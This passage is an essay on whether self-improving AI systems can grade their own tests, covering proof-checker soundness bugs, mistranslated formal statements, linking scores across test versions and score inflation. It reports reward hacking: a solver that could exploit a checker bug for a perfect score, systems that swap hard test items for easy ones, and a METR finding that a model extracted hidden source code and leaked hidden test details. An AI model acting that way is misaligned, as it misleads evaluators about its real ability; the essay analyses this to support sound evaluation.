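No program can sort every possible statement into those that have a proof and those that don't. This affects scores because even a much stronger system couldn't always tell a conjecture that has no proof from one that is hard to prove.

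Software errors are a more immediate worry. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, borrows Terence Tao's phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs". A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. The paper concludes that relying on one small trusted program creates a single point of collapse. That seems too strong, because developers can fix a bug and recheck all the stored proofs, and an independently written second checker would probably not have the same bug. But a solver rewarded for every accepted proof may find a bug that no mathematician would and learn to use it. The solver would then have a perfect score without proving anything, so someone outside the loop has to keep testing the checker.

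### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A formal statement may not express what its author meant. Fermat's last theorem is the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If a translator leaves out the word "positive", the formal statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A solver could refute it in one line and get credit for one of the hardest items on the test.

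Other mistakes come from the conventions of the formal language. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The harmless-looking claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n is false, because 0 − 1 equals 0.

A proof checker can't find such faults, because the intended meaning isn't part of the formal statement. A second model could translate the statement back into English to compare with the original, but if both models misread a term in the same way, the translation would still match.

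Human review is more practical than it sounds because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, while its proof takes well over a hundred pages. People could also check only a random sample. If they found five unfaithful statements in a sample of 100, the rate in the whole collection would probably be between about 2% and 11%. Checking the sample would take the same effort whether the collection held a thousand statements or a million, but the system would still depend on people, who would have to check a new sample whenever it began to write a new kind of statement.

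### Hard but irrelevant

Solving harder problems shows greater ability only if the problems require the ability that the test is meant to measure. The factors of a 600-digit number are extremely hard to find, but a system that found them might be no better at medicine or at most of mathematics. The same problem arises when conjecturers are rewarded for difficulty and write convoluted theorems.

Chen, Wang and Qu draw a similar distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. They rank the signals that a system can use to judge its work, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of itself at the bottom, and find that systems using higher-ranked signals have shown stronger self-improvement. But they treat deciding what deserves evaluation as a separate, earlier problem that better verifiers don't solve.

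Chojecki's theory offers proponents a partial reply. If a system's scores change only gradually between similar tests, then its score on an untried test differs from its score on a known one by at most

L · d,

where d is the distance between the two tests and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. With L = 2 and d = 0.05, the scores differ by at most 0.1, so a modest number of well-spaced tests could cover a whole region of ability. However, Chojecki has no data on L for any real system, and someone still has to decide which region matters.

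### Linking scores through shared items

Suppose a system writes a new test each year and always solves 50% of it. The constant score doesn't show whether the system has improved, and neither does STP's supply of barely provable conjectures. The new items may also test something different from the old ones.

Testing experts deal with this by including some of the old items in the new test. A simple model of the results gives each solver an ability a and each item a difficulty b, and sets the chance of success at

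P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

This is the Elo formula in different units, with the item in place of the opponent. A solver has a 50% chance of solving the item when its ability a equals the item's difficulty b, and an 88% chance when a is two units higher than b.

If the old model also attempts the new items, there are four scores to compare. The table shows two cases in which the system would report 50% in both years.

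| | Old model, old items | New model, old items | Old model, new items | New model, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rises | 50% | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Items change in kind | 50% | 50% | 12% | 50% |

In the first case, the new model solves 88% of the shared items, which puts its ability two units above the old model's. It solves half of the new items, so these must be two units harder than the old ones. The formula then predicts that the old model will solve 12% of the new items, and it does. The model has therefore improved, even though its score stayed at 50%.

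In the second case, suppose the old items are algebra problems and the new ones are questions about long contracts. The new model is no better at algebra, so the formula puts both models at the same ability and both sets of items at the same difficulty. The old model should then solve half of the contract questions, but it solves only 12%. This contradiction shows that the two kinds of item don't belong on one scale. The new model is better at reading contracts and no better at algebra, and the formula can't determine whether that is progress overall.

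Random errors in the links do little harm. With 100 shared items that the new model solves 88% of the time, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 0.3 units. Over ten yearly links the error grows to about 1 unit, which is small compared with a total gain of 20. Gradual change in the items is a greater danger, because it can make ability appear to rise without end, as ratings do when players beat each other in a cycle. Training on the old items, as the solver does in most self-play systems, would also spoil the link, because the new model might then solve 88% of them from memory.

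In January, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, changed its main collection of software tasks but kept many of the existing ones. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228, and it updated 53 tasks. METR also keeps the scale steady by estimating how long a human expert takes to complete each task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance is one half. The difficulty of a new task therefore doesn't depend on which models can solve it. But the method requires tasks that people can do, or whose length they can at least estimate, so it would be hard to extend far beyond human ability.

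### The incentive to make the test easier

A system rewarded for its score on its own test can increase its reward either by improving or by making the test easier. Suppose a week of training would raise its score from 50% to 55%, while replacing the hard items with easy ones would raise it to 95%. Any procedure that keeps the change with the highest reward will keep the easier test.

Replacing this incentive with a reward for difficulty can lead to convoluted items, and a reward for agreement can lead to identical answers. A stronger system still has such incentives and would probably be better at finding changes that raise its score. The usual protection is to keep part of the metric outside the system's control.

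Protecting the scoring rule is as important as protecting the items. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task rules out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

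The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR counts cheating as failure in its standard method, but doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

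An automatic grader that checked only whether the final tests passed would have reported the figure of over 270 hours. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend rather than on these figures. A system with only its own test would not have had that other evidence.

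### The case for imperfect checking

Proponents can reply that these objections demand too much, since human learners also check their own work imperfectly. A student can check a solution by putting it back into the equation, and a writer can reread a draft, and both improve without a perfect judge. Mathematics has also advanced without an outside referee, even though mathematicians with similar training check one another's proofs and sometimes share a mistake for years.

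This view has theoretical support. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a learned verifier can turn a weak generator into one that is right with high probability, provided the generator can always extend a correct partial solution to a complete one. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a judge that picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, using scores that have a correlation of ρ with true quality. The expected gain is ρ times a perfect judge's gain. With 4,096 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the imperfect judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain.

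A system can learn a lot from half of the possible gain, but the judge's scores would exaggerate that gain because the winning score is partly luck. Measured in standard deviations, the judge's scores would rise twice as much as true quality. The simulation also keeps the correlation fixed, while a solver that trains against a judge can learn to produce the answers that the judge overrates.

The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Lu and colleagues liken the models' leniency towards their own answers to people's known tendency to rate themselves more favourably than the evidence warrants. People can learn in spite of this bias, but universities still decide whether students have earned their degrees. People also get corrections they didn't arrange, such as when a bridge cracks or a rival looks for the mistake in a proof. Mathematicians may share many assumptions, but they have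 an incentive to find one another's errors, which a judge that shares the solver's reward benefits from overlooking.

A weaker conclusion is easier to defend. Yang and colleagues require only that a self-improving system run without continuous human supervision, and they allow it to use outside verifiers. If people have chosen what to measure and an exact check exists, such a system could write and grade new items for a long time without further help. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work they surveyed improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Few systems also rewrite their own standard of improvement without anyone reviewing the result, so there is little direct evidence on whether the stronger conclusion could hold.
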